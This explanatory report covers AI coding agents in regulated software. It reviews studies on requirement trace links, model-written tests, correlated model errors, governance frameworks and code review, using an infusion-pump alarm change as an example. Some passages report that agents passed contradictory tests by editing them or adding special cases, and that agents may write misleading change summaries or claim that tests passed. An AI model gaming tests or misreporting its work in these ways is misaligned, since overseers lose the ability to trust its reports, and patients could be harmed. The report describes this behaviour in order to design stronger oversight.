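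## How well AI agents handle requirements, trace links and tests

Nobody can yet qualify a language model to write flight code unchecked, so the work it saves depends on how many mistakes it makes and how easily people can find them. Researchers have started counting these mistakes, mostly in experiments on business software or simulated devices, because public trials on code for certified aircraft or medical devices are hard to find. Many of the experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But some weaknesses come from the information the model is given, and those may last longer.

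### Finding links after the code exists

A team that inherits code without trace links, or lets an agent write code without recording any, has to work out afterwards which files implement which requirement. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) gave this task to the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, using three Java systems: a tourism service, a healthcare application and Dronology, which manages drones. Together the systems have 246 requirements, 526 code files and 987 links that the benchmarks count as correct.

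Earlier tools search for the files whose wording most resembles the requirement, then ask a model about each one, so the model never receives a file the search misses. For the healthcare system, a search that returned 20 files per requirement found only 152 of the 286 correct links. Newer models can read a whole program of this size at once, so Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the code and one requirement at a time.

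The study tested a cautious prompt and an inclusive one, which told the model to prefer a wrong link to a missed one. It also tested two arrangements of several agents, all running on GPT-5. In the self-correction arrangement, a critic looked for wrong links and another agent revised the list. In the debate arrangement, one agent argued for including files, another for leaving them out, and a judge decided.

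In the table, precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of correct links that the method found. The counts are totals for the three systems, and the percentages are averages across them.

| Method | Links proposed | Correct | Correct links missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then GPT-5 | 961 | 401 | 586 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
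| Single agent, cautious prompt | 1,173 | 473 | 514 | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Single agent, inclusive prompt | 4,759 | 788 | 199 | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Self-correction, inclusive prompt | 2,655 | 640 | 347 | 26.9% | 66.5% |
| Debate, inclusive prompt | 3,062 | 682 | 305 | 24.5% | 71.0% |

The single agent with the inclusive prompt found about four in five of the correct links, but five in six of its proposals were wrong. An engineer would have to check 4,759 proposed links, only a tenth of the possible pairs of requirement and file. The debate shortened the list by about a third but lost 106 correct links.

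Banerjee and colleagues rank the methods by a score that weights recall more than precision. The debate gets 49.5%, the single agent 46.3% and the search-based method 41.5%. The search-based method reached 46.6% when they gave it the inclusive prompt too, so much of the single agent's lead on this score came from the prompt.

For certification, a missed link is usually worse than a wrong one, because an engineer reviewing the list will come across the wrong links but has no reason to look for the missing ones. Results were worst for the drone system, whose "shall" requirements are the closest of the three to avionics practice. The single agent missed 30% of the drone system's links, and the debate missed half. A few of the drone requirements apply to the whole system without naming a component, so each links to many files.

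Code quality also mattered. A comment in the tourism code, mistranslated from Italian, described the opposite of what the function does. Such comments can mislead a model that treats them as evidence of behaviour. In the healthcare system, the model missed a 765-line file in which only a small part concerned the requirement. Even a correct link leads only to a file, so a DO-178C reviewer would still have to find the relevant lines.

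Links from requirements to tests seem to be harder to identify than links to components. In *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability*, Essam, Wael and colleagues (2026), from the company CairoMotive, tested a pipeline of agents on 535 requirements, components and test specifications from six car subsystems, including emergency braking and battery management. A search narrows the candidates to about ten, then a language model judges each pair and gives a confidence score. Overall precision was 90% and recall 69%. On a score that combines the two, links from requirements to components reached 0.83 and those to tests 0.71.

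At this recall, about 94 of a project's 300 correct links would be missing, and an assessor who asked to see the test for each requirement would soon find the gaps. That makes it hard to accept Essam and colleagues' claim that this recall meets the completeness requirements of the car industry's ISO 26262.

Another of their experiments shows that traces can easily look complete until the links are checked for conflicts. The share of complete trace paths was 100% without that check and 34% with it, although the number of links barely changed, at about 65 per subsystem.

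### Building the links in

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates trace links while it writes the code. The system starts from a use case, a structured description of how somebody uses the software, including the conditions that must hold and the steps in order. One agent rewrites the use case in a standard format, another designs the software, a third writes the code, and a fourth tests it.

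A fifth agent maintains a graph linking requirements, design and code. A language model matches each requirement to parts of the design, and an ordinary parser looks for those parts in the code. If a requirement has no counterpart in the design, or a part of the design has no code, the agent reports the gap and the other agents try to fix it, for up to three rounds.

Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and MetaGPT, two older systems in which agents take roles such as architect and programmer. In one example, ChatDev left out the condition that a tourism agency must be logged in before it edits a record. A graph of links could expose an omission like that, but would be much less likely to expose a login check that accepts the wrong password.

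They ran all three systems on 125 use cases, 58 from a tourism system and 67 from an education system, with two models. The table shows the share of tests that the generated code passed:

| Model and use cases | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tourism | 54% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, education | 57% | 25% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tourism | 47% | 17% | 20% |
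| DeepSeek-V3.2, education | 45% | 17% | 16% |

TraceDev did at least twice as well in every row. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because TraceDev also tidies the requirements and produces a design first. Both models are from 2025, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

A language model wrote all 2,141 tests from the use cases and the existing program, and the researchers kept only those that the existing program passed. Code that follows a use case but departs from the existing program could therefore fail. TraceDev's own testing agent also reads the code before writing its tests.

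Three experienced developers rated the results for 20 of the use cases on a scale of 1 to 4, where 3 means the code runs and mostly matches the requirements. TraceDev averaged 3.6 or more with both models, yet its code failed about half of the automated tests. The two measures aren't exactly comparable because the ratings cover only a sample. Still, a product owner who accepts an agent's story after watching the code run could easily be too generous.

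TraceDev's handling of ambiguous requirements would also need to change for regulated work. A step in one use case begins "Check that username and password have length ≥ 5", without specifying who checks. The first agent sensibly fills in "The system". But if an infusion pump requirement read "Check that the line is clear before restarting", filling in "The system" would change a risk control if the hazard analysis assumed that the nurse checks. The agent could propose the rewording, but whoever owns the requirement should approve it.

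In Schlathölter's ReqToCode, the compiler does the checking instead of a model, and the build fails if code refers to a withdrawn requirement. Each requirement in the company's tracking system gets a named code element, such as SWR_101, that contains its title and status. The programmer writes trace(SWR_101) inside the function that implements the requirement, and the tester writes verifiesRequirement(SWR_101) in the test.

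ReqToCode also compares dates, so it can report that a requirement has changed since anyone last edited the code that refers to it. For example, if the aircraft maker cuts the overspeed limit from 500 ms to 300 ms, the program still compiles because the requirement's identifier is the same, but the system can report the change.

An AI agent could use the same elements, and Schlathölter suggests including them in its instructions. He claims that code without a valid reference will fail to build, whoever wrote it, but this contradicts a limitation he lists himself, that the system can't detect a missing reference. The limitation is correct, because a compiler rejects a reference to something that doesn't exist but accepts code that refers to no requirement.

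There is little evidence for ReqToCode. Schlathölter gives an invented example about a car's sensor readings and has a working version, Ariadne, for Java, C and C++, which he uses to trace Ariadne's own requirements. He gives no figures for errors caught or time saved, and no outside team has reported using it. The mechanism is simple enough that it probably does what he claims, but nobody has shown how well it works in a large project.

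### Code for simulated devices

The closest experiment to safety-critical programming is *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026). Agents wrote control software for the ESP32, a common small processor, and the researchers simulated both the processor and the equipment it controlled. The five tasks included keeping a tank's level within limits and stopping a pressure vessel from pressurising while its door is open. Each agent got a plain-text description and could write and run its own tests.

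The researchers then ran hidden tests they had derived from the same description. Every hidden check had to trace back to a statement the agent could read. This is close to the arrangement in DO-178C, where the tester works from the requirements and isn't the author of the code.

They ran seven models three times on each task under four conditions, 420 runs in all. The conditions differed in how much help the agent got. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed for the four strongest models:

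| Model | One attempt, no test tools | Own tests only | Told pass or fail | Told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

In the last two conditions, an agent could resubmit after a failure, within an hour, which accounts for some of the improvement. García-Carrasco and colleagues also estimate that, with only fifteen runs, they could reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points or more. Even so, the Qwen 35B model did no better with its own tests than without them, and more than twice as well when it received feedback on its errors from tests it had not written.

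Agents can easily write tests that leave some requirements unchecked. In the tank task, the pump must switch on below a level of 30 and off above 80, keep its previous state in between, and shut off if the sensor has sent no valid reading for a second. An agent might test the two limits, see both tests pass, and never check the middle range or the loss of valid readings.

The hardest task resembles the overspeed filter. The controller must count three clear readings in a row before it lets the water settle, wait at least 400 ms before draining, and start again if the water turns cloudy. Working with only its own tests, gpt-5.4 passed this task in two of three runs, and no other model passed it.

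OpenAI has released stronger models since gpt-5.4, and the study's five tasks may soon be too easy to tell the best ones apart. The study also omits many of the difficulties of real devices, such as noisy sensors and faulty wiring. A model that gets 14 out of 15 small controllers right is useful for programming, but the faulty one would still have to be caught before it was used on a pressure vessel.

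Agents can also pass the tests they are shown by working around them. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 paper by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. An agent could then pass only by ignoring the description, for example by editing a test or writing a special case for it. GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time on one set of tasks. Hiding the tests almost stopped this. Because the contradictions were deliberate, the figure doesn't indicate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, and newer models may behave differently. The result does show why passing tests are weak evidence when the agent could see or change them.

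### Tests from the requirement or from the code

Whether a model writes a test from the requirement or from the code depends largely on what people give it, and they usually give it the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches that use language models to generate the expected results of tests. Three-quarters of these approaches include the program under test in the prompt.

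Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what can go wrong when a model writes regression tests. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct new code, and had it write tests for the changed lines. The model had up to six rounds to make each test pass.

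Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and would fail if somebody corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on faulty and correct code.

Test generators would do worse in ordinary practice than in the study by Charoosaei and colleagues. Most generators discard any test that fails on the current code, and only those tests can reveal a fault in it. The researchers kept some of them in order to count them.

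After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. A programmer who corrects the fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong. These figures show what a model does when the code is its main guide to what the software should do. They don't predict what would happen on an avionics project, because the faults were artificial and the model had no written requirement to consult.

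The same paper cites two earlier experiments with differing results. Konstantinou and others found that tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. Haroon and others altered the behaviour of thousands of programs, and many model-written tests still matched the original behaviour. The models seem to have relied partly on what such code usually does. That helps if the code contains a common mistake, but it could produce a wrong test for an unusual requirement, such as a filter that counts two high readings out of three.

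A model can also write a test's expected results without seeing the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) examined ten real bugs from a Java library, with a plain-language requirement for each based on the developers' fix. Five openly available models wrote code to compute the expected results from only the requirement and the function's name and structure. DeepSeek-V3, the best, agreed with the researchers' reading of the requirement in 89% of test cases on average, and with the actual program in 86%. Four of the five models agreed more often with that reading than with the program, but only by two to three percentage points.

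This was a small pilot study, and better models have since been released. The best model in the study was still wrong in about one case in ten, so tests that a model writes from requirements need review too. Mistakes in these tests should be easier to notice than mistakes in tests written from the code. If a model misreads the requirement and the code is correct, the test fails and somebody investigates, whereas a test that copies a fault from the code passes and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

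The standards' demand for requirements-based tests matters more with agents than with people, because an agent has only the information in its instructions, files and training. A human tester who reads the code may also remember a conversation with a pilot, or wonder why an alarm takes two seconds. If nobody has written down that an oven must stop heating within one second, an agent that reads a two-second delay in the oven's code will probably write a test that expects two seconds. It can write such tests for every function in the program in an afternoon, and the coverage report will show high coverage even where the tests confirm errors in the code.

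### Whether a second agent makes different mistakes

Having a second agent check the first helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and there has long been reason to doubt that they will.

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing this idea. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

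Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. Shared failures would have been rare if the programs had failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard, although they had never spoken to each other.

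Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were not about software, so the exact figure may not apply to code review.

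The study by Banerjee and colleagues gives a rough measure of how well extra agents correct trace links. With the inclusive prompt, which asked for doubtful links too, the single agent proposed 3,971 wrong links. Adding a critic and a reviser that ran on the same model left 2,015 wrong links, about half, and removed about a fifth of the correct ones. Many of the wrong links should have been easy to remove, since the prompt had asked for doubtful ones.

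Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. If a second reviewer is just as good and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one error in a hundred. If the second misses half of the errors that got past the first, both will miss one in twenty. The second review still helps, but much less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence alone. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review that covers systems in which several agents agree on an expected result, cautions that people must interpret this agreement in light of the requirements. Three agents that have all read the two-second delay in the oven's code may well agree that two seconds is correct, even if the requirements specify a different delay.

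Using a different company's model for the second agent probably helps somewhat. Giving that agent different information may help more, although no experiment described here compares the two directly. An agent that sees the requirement "heating stops within one second" and can run the oven's software, but can't read its code, can't copy a two-second delay from that code. It could still misread the requirement in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Catching mistakes that both agents are likely to make requires a check by something that doesn't work like a language model, such as a test on a real oven with a stopwatch or a person who knows how quickly a child can reach in.

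## Delegating regulated work to an AI agent in increments

AI agents miss trace links, copy faults from code into tests, and tend to overlook the same things as other agents, so a company can't safely hand an agent a whole regulated project and wait for the result. Neither DO-178C nor IEC 62304 has rules for delegating work to an agent. The best available guide is probably how human teams adapted the standards to short iterations.

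### What carries over from human teams

Human teams agree on the main hazards, the architecture and the high-level requirements before the first iteration. An agent needs this baseline even more than a new employee does, because it can't pick up missing background from colleagues. For the infusion pump, the baseline would include the rule that the nurse must hear a warning whenever the pump automatically stops delivering the drug. The agent should be able to read the baseline but not edit it.

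The details can wait until the team takes up a task, but a person has to settle them before the agent writes code. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers do this at Infobip, a communications company. The engineers put most of their effort into research and planning. They then record each task's goal, dependencies, acceptance criteria and method of checking, and the agent does each task in a fresh session. If a task is badly defined, the engineer rewrites it instead of patching the code, much as a DO-178C team sends back a faulty requirement. The Infobip team has no measurements showing that this works better than a loose request.

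One practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) observed that weak specifications now pass straight into the code, because a language model implements them without the objections an experienced engineer would raise.

Even a careful brief leaves some choices unsettled, and the agent will have to make them. DO-178C's procedure for derived requirements suits these choices well. The agent lists each one that affects what the software does, with the reason for it, and a person accepts or rejects it. An accepted choice becomes a numbered requirement with its own test. The list leaves out variable names and similar details, because the reviewer would soon stop reading a list that included them.

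The definition of done needs only two additions. A person or agent that has not seen the code should write the tests from the requirement, and the results should come directly from the test runner, not from an agent's summary.

An agent may finish a task in twenty minutes, so a formal design review of every task would be pointless. TIR45's layers suggest that a person could accept each task and the team could hold the formal review at release, when it can test all the changes together.

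### Agile-V and Agentic Agile-V

*Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes the fullest published version of this arrangement. One agent turns an engineer's plain-language request into requirements with acceptance criteria, and another checks that they are feasible. A person approves the requirements before the agents build anything. Then one agent writes the code while another writes tests from the requirements alone, and neither sees the other's work. Other agents run the tests and log the reasons for each decision. A person approves the result before release.

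Koch and Wellbrock tried this on a small program that controls a logic analyser, an instrument that records electronic signals. They went through the process twice, first to build the program and then to change it. The finished program had about 500 lines of code, 8 requirements and 54 passing tests. The engineer needed only six prompts each time.

The first version had also passed all its tests, but those tests didn't cover invalid input. In the second round, the checking agent found ten problems, six of them major, including gaps in how the program handled invalid input. Some of the problems came from the redesign, so it isn't clear how many the first round had missed.

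Koch and Wellbrock estimate that the engineer contributed about 10% of the architecture decisions. In flight software, any of the other decisions that changed the software's behavior would count as a derived requirement, and a person giving six prompts has little opportunity to consider each one.

They also claim that the method costs 10 to 50 times less than traditional development. They compare four hours of an engineer's time and a few dollars of computing with a formula's estimate of 104 hours for a traditional team, but no team did the work for comparison. They evaluated their own method, and no outside auditor has checked whether the records would satisfy a standard. The trial shows that the process can run from start to finish on a small, well-defined project, but not that it's safe to use for a pump's software.

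Koch (2026), in *Agentic Agile-V*, extends the method to more kinds of work. His main rule is that an engineer may explore an idea in conversation with an agent, but the agent must build from a short brief that a person has reviewed. A long chat contains abandoned ideas and unstated assumptions, and a reviewer can't tell which message the agent followed. Each task then goes through six steps, which he calls SCOPE-V:

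- **Specify.** Write the brief, with its scope, acceptance criteria and required evidence.
- **Constrain.** Set limits, such as no edits to unrelated files and no new third-party code without a reason.
- **Orchestrate.** Have the agent inspect the existing code, propose a plan, and then work in small pieces.
- **Prove.** Collect test results and other evidence suited to the risk.
- **Evolve.** Add lessons to the instructions and tests, and remove instructions that no longer apply.
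- **Verify.** Repeat the checks before, during and after the change, including after release.

The amount of evidence depends on the task's risk level:

| Level | Typical tasks | Evidence | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, exploratory | Throwaway prototype | A quick trial | Optional |
| R1, routine | Documentation, small code clean-ups | Targeted tests, automatic code checks, summary of changes | Normal code review |
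| R2, production | New features, bug fixes | Regression tests, security checks, a way to undo the change | Mandatory approval |
| R3, high assurance | Medical, hardware and safety-related work | Traceable requirements, independent tests, simulation or hardware tests where they apply, audit record | Explicit sign-off and a release decision |

The pump alarm is clearly R3. A company would have to adjust Koch's examples, though, because Koch puts documentation under R1, and a mistake in the pump's instructions about muting the alarm could be as dangerous as a mistake in the code.

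Koch built the framework from other people's research and hasn't tested it. One of the open questions he lists is whether reviewed briefs improve agents' results.

### GAIE and its modelled speed

The GAIE framework also matches human oversight to risk, but it comes from banking. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts coding tasks by whether they affect a function that regulators want people to oversee, how close they are to customers, whether the company can undo them, and whether they involve personal data. Each task then goes into one of three tiers:

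- In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes code, and approves the result before it goes live.
- In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves the release.
- In Tier 3, the code goes live automatically if it passes its checks, and the company monitors it afterwards.

Kang estimates that companies would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned agents. He assumed every input to that estimate and had no data from a company using the framework. His method also seems to overstate the result. He averages the speeds of the three tiers, weighted by their share of the tasks, but slow tasks take up more of the day than fast ones. If half of the tasks run at full speed and half at half speed, the average is 75%, but the work takes one and a half times as long, so the true figure is 67%. Adding up the times instead gives lower results:

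| | Cautious | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: share of tasks, speed kept | 15%, 45% | 10%, 55% | 5%, 65% |
| Tier 2: share of tasks, speed kept | 25%, 80% | 20%, 85% | 15%, 90% |
| Tier 3: share of tasks, speed kept | 60%, 95% | 70%, 98% | 80%, 100% |
| Overall, as Kang calculates it | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Overall, from total time | 78% | 88% | 96% |

The mix of tasks matters more than the method of calculation. A pump maker that puts 70% of its tasks in Tier 1, 20% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3 would keep about 62% with Kang's central speeds, and only if a reviewer is always free when a task is ready.

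The sorting rules also need fixing before anyone adopts them. Kang intends uncertain cases to go to Tier 1, and claims that a higher risk never leads to a lower tier. But his rules put all remaining customer-facing tasks in Tier 2 before checking whether the classification is uncertain or the code feeds directly into a regulated function. As a result, a customer-facing task that feeds directly into such a function goes into Tier 2, while an internal task that does the same goes into Tier 1. Putting those two checks first would fix this.

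Kang lets a type of task move down a tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if it meets several other conditions. That threshold may suit a bank's internal tools, but 20 clean releases would be weak evidence for moving a pump task down. The mute fault appeared only when a sensor failed within two minutes of someone silencing another alarm, and 20 releases could easily pass without that happening.

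### Rules for the agent's instructions

Agents also follow standing instructions, often in a file called AGENTS.md, which sets out a project's rules and habits. Zietsman proposes standards for these files, modelled on DO-178C and DO-330. He accepts that engineers can't trace a language model's behaviour to requirements as they can with ordinary code, but an instruction file is a fixed document that people can check. Under his proposal, the file should link each rule to evidence that the agent follows it, define what evidence is good enough, and state when the file expires.

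For the pump, the instruction "Treat the pressure reading as lost after one second" could include the number of its requirement, the name of its test, and a note that somebody must review the instruction if the company changes the sensor.

Zietsman scored 34 public instruction files and found that none stated when it would expire. In a companion study, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026), 37% of the scores fell below his threshold for completeness. Language models did the scoring using criteria he wrote, which he acknowledges is circular. The finding about expiry is more convincing because anyone can check it by reading the files.

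Nobody has shown that files with higher scores lead to fewer mistakes, and longer files may do harm. Koch cites one study that linked instruction files to shorter running times and another in which unnecessary requirements made agents less successful. Kapetanovic and colleagues keep each correction to a single line because models follow instructions less accurately the more of them they are given. A company could therefore give the agent only the rules and keep the links and expiry conditions in a separate record for people.

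### One change to the pump alarm

The pump team still has to stop the false alarms that sound when a patient bends an arm. Raising the pressure limit would delay some warnings too much, so the team decides to have the alarm ignore short peaks in pressure.

An engineer raises a change request and writes a brief, and a colleague reviews it:

| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Sound the blocked-line alarm only if the pressure stays above the limit for five seconds |
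| Leave unchanged | The pressure limit, the mute and the rule for a silent sensor |
| Code the agent may edit | The alarm component |
| Acceptance criteria | A two-second peak causes no tone. If the line stays blocked, the tone sounds within half a second of the end of the five seconds. |
| Evidence | Tests from a separate agent, run on a real pump; updated trace links and hazard analysis |
| Risk | Class C, R3 |

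Before writing any code, the agent must list the choices the brief leaves open. It finds one. The old requirement stopped the motor and sounded the tone at the same time, but the brief doesn't specify what the motor should do during the five seconds.

If the motor stops at once, the pump stops delivering the drug without warning the nurse, which breaks the high-level requirement for an audible warning. If the motor keeps running, it pushes more drug into the blocked line, and the patient gets a larger surge when the line clears.

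The engineer takes the question to the safety specialist, who works out how much extra drug would enter the line. At 1 ml per hour the amount is negligible. At 600 ml per hour it is 0.83 ml, on top of the 0.5 ml already stored in the line. She decides that the motor should keep running, but that the wait should end after five seconds or after another 0.05 ml, whichever comes first:

| Flow rate | Extra drug in five seconds | Wait under the new rule |
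|---|---|---|
| 1 ml per hour | 0.0014 ml | 5 seconds |
| 60 ml per hour | 0.083 ml | 3 seconds |
| 600 ml per hour | 0.83 ml | 0.3 seconds |

The team records this as a new requirement, records the reason for it, and links it to the hazard. It also corrects the acceptance criteria, because a two-second peak at 600 ml per hour will still set off the alarm. A nurse on the project confirms that this is acceptable.

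The agent writes the code only after that. A second agent, which can read the requirements but not the code, writes tests for all three flow rates. It also writes a test in which the sensor fails during the wait, when the one-second rule must still apply. The tests run on a real pump, and the coding agent can't edit them. An engineer reads the code, the tests and the updated hazard analysis before accepting the change. At release, the team reruns every test, holds the formal design review, and has nurses use the pump on a ward.

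The agent might not have noticed that it was making a choice. It could have delayed the command to stop the motor by the same five seconds as the tone. The code would have met every acceptance criterion in the original brief, and the trace would have been complete.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't read everything that agents produce and should instead examine the evidence, assumptions and uncertainties that the agent reports. That helps with the choices an agent reports, but not with the ones it misses. Anyone who read the changed code would see that the motor now stops later than before, so a person should still read the changed code in class C software.

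### The limit on speed

If agents produce 40 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to review each one, review takes 10 hours a day, however quickly the agents work. One practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* said that manual review usually takes three to four times as long as generating the code. If review takes three times as long, a change generated in 5 minutes needs 15 minutes of review, so generating it instantly would save only a quarter of the total time.

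A company could review related changes together, match the review to the risk, or let tools do some of the checking. The times below are illustrative:

| Approach | Assumptions | Review per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review each change separately | 40 changes, 15 minutes each | 10 hours |
| Group related changes | 8 groups of five, 45 minutes each | 6 hours |
| Automate some of the evidence | 40 changes, 9 minutes each | 6 hours |
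| Use risk tiers, mostly internal tools | 28 changes without review, 8 at 15 minutes, 4 at 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Use risk tiers, mostly alarm software | 4 changes without review, 8 at 15 minutes, 28 at 30 minutes | 16 hours |

Grouping changes for review saves time only if they share something, such as a requirement or a hazard, so that the reviewer learns the background only once. Large mixed groups make review harder. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 158 of 225 respondents said AI-written changes were harder to approve than human-written ones, and 42 of those 158 blamed the size or volume of the changes.

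Delegating by risk tier is the fastest approach for a company with plenty of low-risk work and the slowest for a team that works only on alarms. Automating the evidence saves time on trace links, coding rules and coverage, though in aviation the company may have to qualify the tools first.

A pump maker can combine these methods, but making fewer changes is simpler, since an alarm doesn't need 40 a day. With eight changes a day, review takes two hours, and the agents can spend the rest of their time on prototypes, simulators and extra tests.

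### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code because agents can look for defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team faster and more cheaply. He thinks the worst arrangement is for agents to write code and people to review it, because reviewers can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks correct. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

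He offers no new data, but a benchmark lets us test part of his argument. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) covers 1,800 review tasks from real software projects. The best reviewing agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards.

Suppose that human reviewers would catch 600 of 1,000 bugs before merging, and that the other 400 would be discovered later. At those rates, the agent would find about 735 of the 1,000, and the agent and reviewers together would find about 857. On this evidence, Monperrus is right that an agent can beat a human reviewer, since it would find more bugs unless people caught over about three-quarters of them. But a company that dropped its human reviewers would miss about 120 more bugs than one that used both. That may be acceptable for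 a shopping website, but not for an infusion pump.

The calculation leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, which favors the agent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 rejected or abandoned changes that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the agents' comments were useful.

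Agents scored much lower on other benchmarks. The best agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found about a third of known defects. The agents in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tested older systems, found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and often looked at different aspects of the code than the reviewers did. Differences in the models and the kinds of defect probably explain much of the variation, but the results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on one good score.

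Monperrus suggests having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree. This helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Agents in the 1,800-task benchmark also sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change. If an agent writes "no change to motor behaviour" above the pump's new code, a reviewing agent may accept this without checking the code.

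*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), another paper by Zietsman, objects that an agent reviewing AI-written code without a specification checks the code against itself, not against what people wanted. He would write executable specifications first, then run conventional checks, and leave AI reviewers the structural questions that tests can't settle. His experiments are small and, by his description, contrived, but this order still makes sense for regulated work, which already has written requirements. An agent could review the alarm code before the engineer, who remains responsible for approving it.

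### False paperwork and ritual approval

Agents can write requirements, trace links and test reports with almost no effort, but neat writing doesn't make them correct. One respondent in *Plausible Is Not Enough* wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

The reliability of evidence depends on how it was produced. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives the example of a program that wrongly accepts the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report as proof that the tests ran. If the test runner writes the results and the agent can't edit them, an agent that skips the tests has no results to present.

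The results must also identify the system tested. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a company that approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen records, all of which left the system's identity blank. Azarang surveyed 47 platforms for building and running software and found that none, by default, recorded a verifiable identity for an AI system's model, instructions and tools together. Ordinary software like the pump's is easier to identify. The build system can compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the approver can sign for the version with that hash.

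Machines can't produce the judgements in the records, such as why 0.05 ml is an acceptable limit. An agent could write a convincing reason for any number, so the safety specialist should write that reason herself. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), nearly 60% of respondents said they now ask for things like a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a named owner before they review a change.

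Accurate records don't help if the person signing them has stopped reading them. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval turns into a ritual once changes arrive much faster than people can understand them. The signature looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change or only saw that the tests had passed. They think adding more automated tests can make this worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. They see three options: producing fewer changes, making someone responsible for whole batches, or letting the system approve its own work and holding the organisation liable.

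They present this as a logical argument and have no data, but practitioners do describe the problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes one who has seen senior engineers "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". It also describes reviewers who distrust AI-written code and examine it more closely. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 125 respondents (62.5%) said they had adopted deeper checks. People may overstate their own diligence, but ritual approval doesn't seem inevitable.

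For regulated work, a limit on changes is probably the best of the three options. Batch ownership would make a manager responsible for the pump but wouldn't replace the person who reads the motor code. Letting the system approve itself would conflict with aviation's requirement for independent checks at the higher software levels.

A company can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers ask for modifications. A more direct test is to plant a known fault in a practice change every few weeks and count how many reviewers find it. If they approve the change in two minutes, the company is probably producing more changes than they can review carefully, whatever its records show.

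### Work without executable tests

Much regulated work consists of documents that nobody can run. Most of the process still applies to them, but the checking is harder. Compare a procedure for cleaning the pump with a court filing about an unpaid bill:

| Element | Cleaning procedure | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Early baseline | The danger of liquid entering the pump, the approved disinfectants | The facts, the filing deadline, what the client wants |
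| Choice the agent must flag | How long to leave the disinfectant on | Which of two contract clauses to rely on |
| Trace links | From each step to the manufacturer's instructions | From each claim to a document or a court decision |
| Closest thing to a test | Somebody who has never seen the procedure follows it word for word on a spare pump | A tool confirms that the cited cases exist and the quotations match; a colleague argues the other side |
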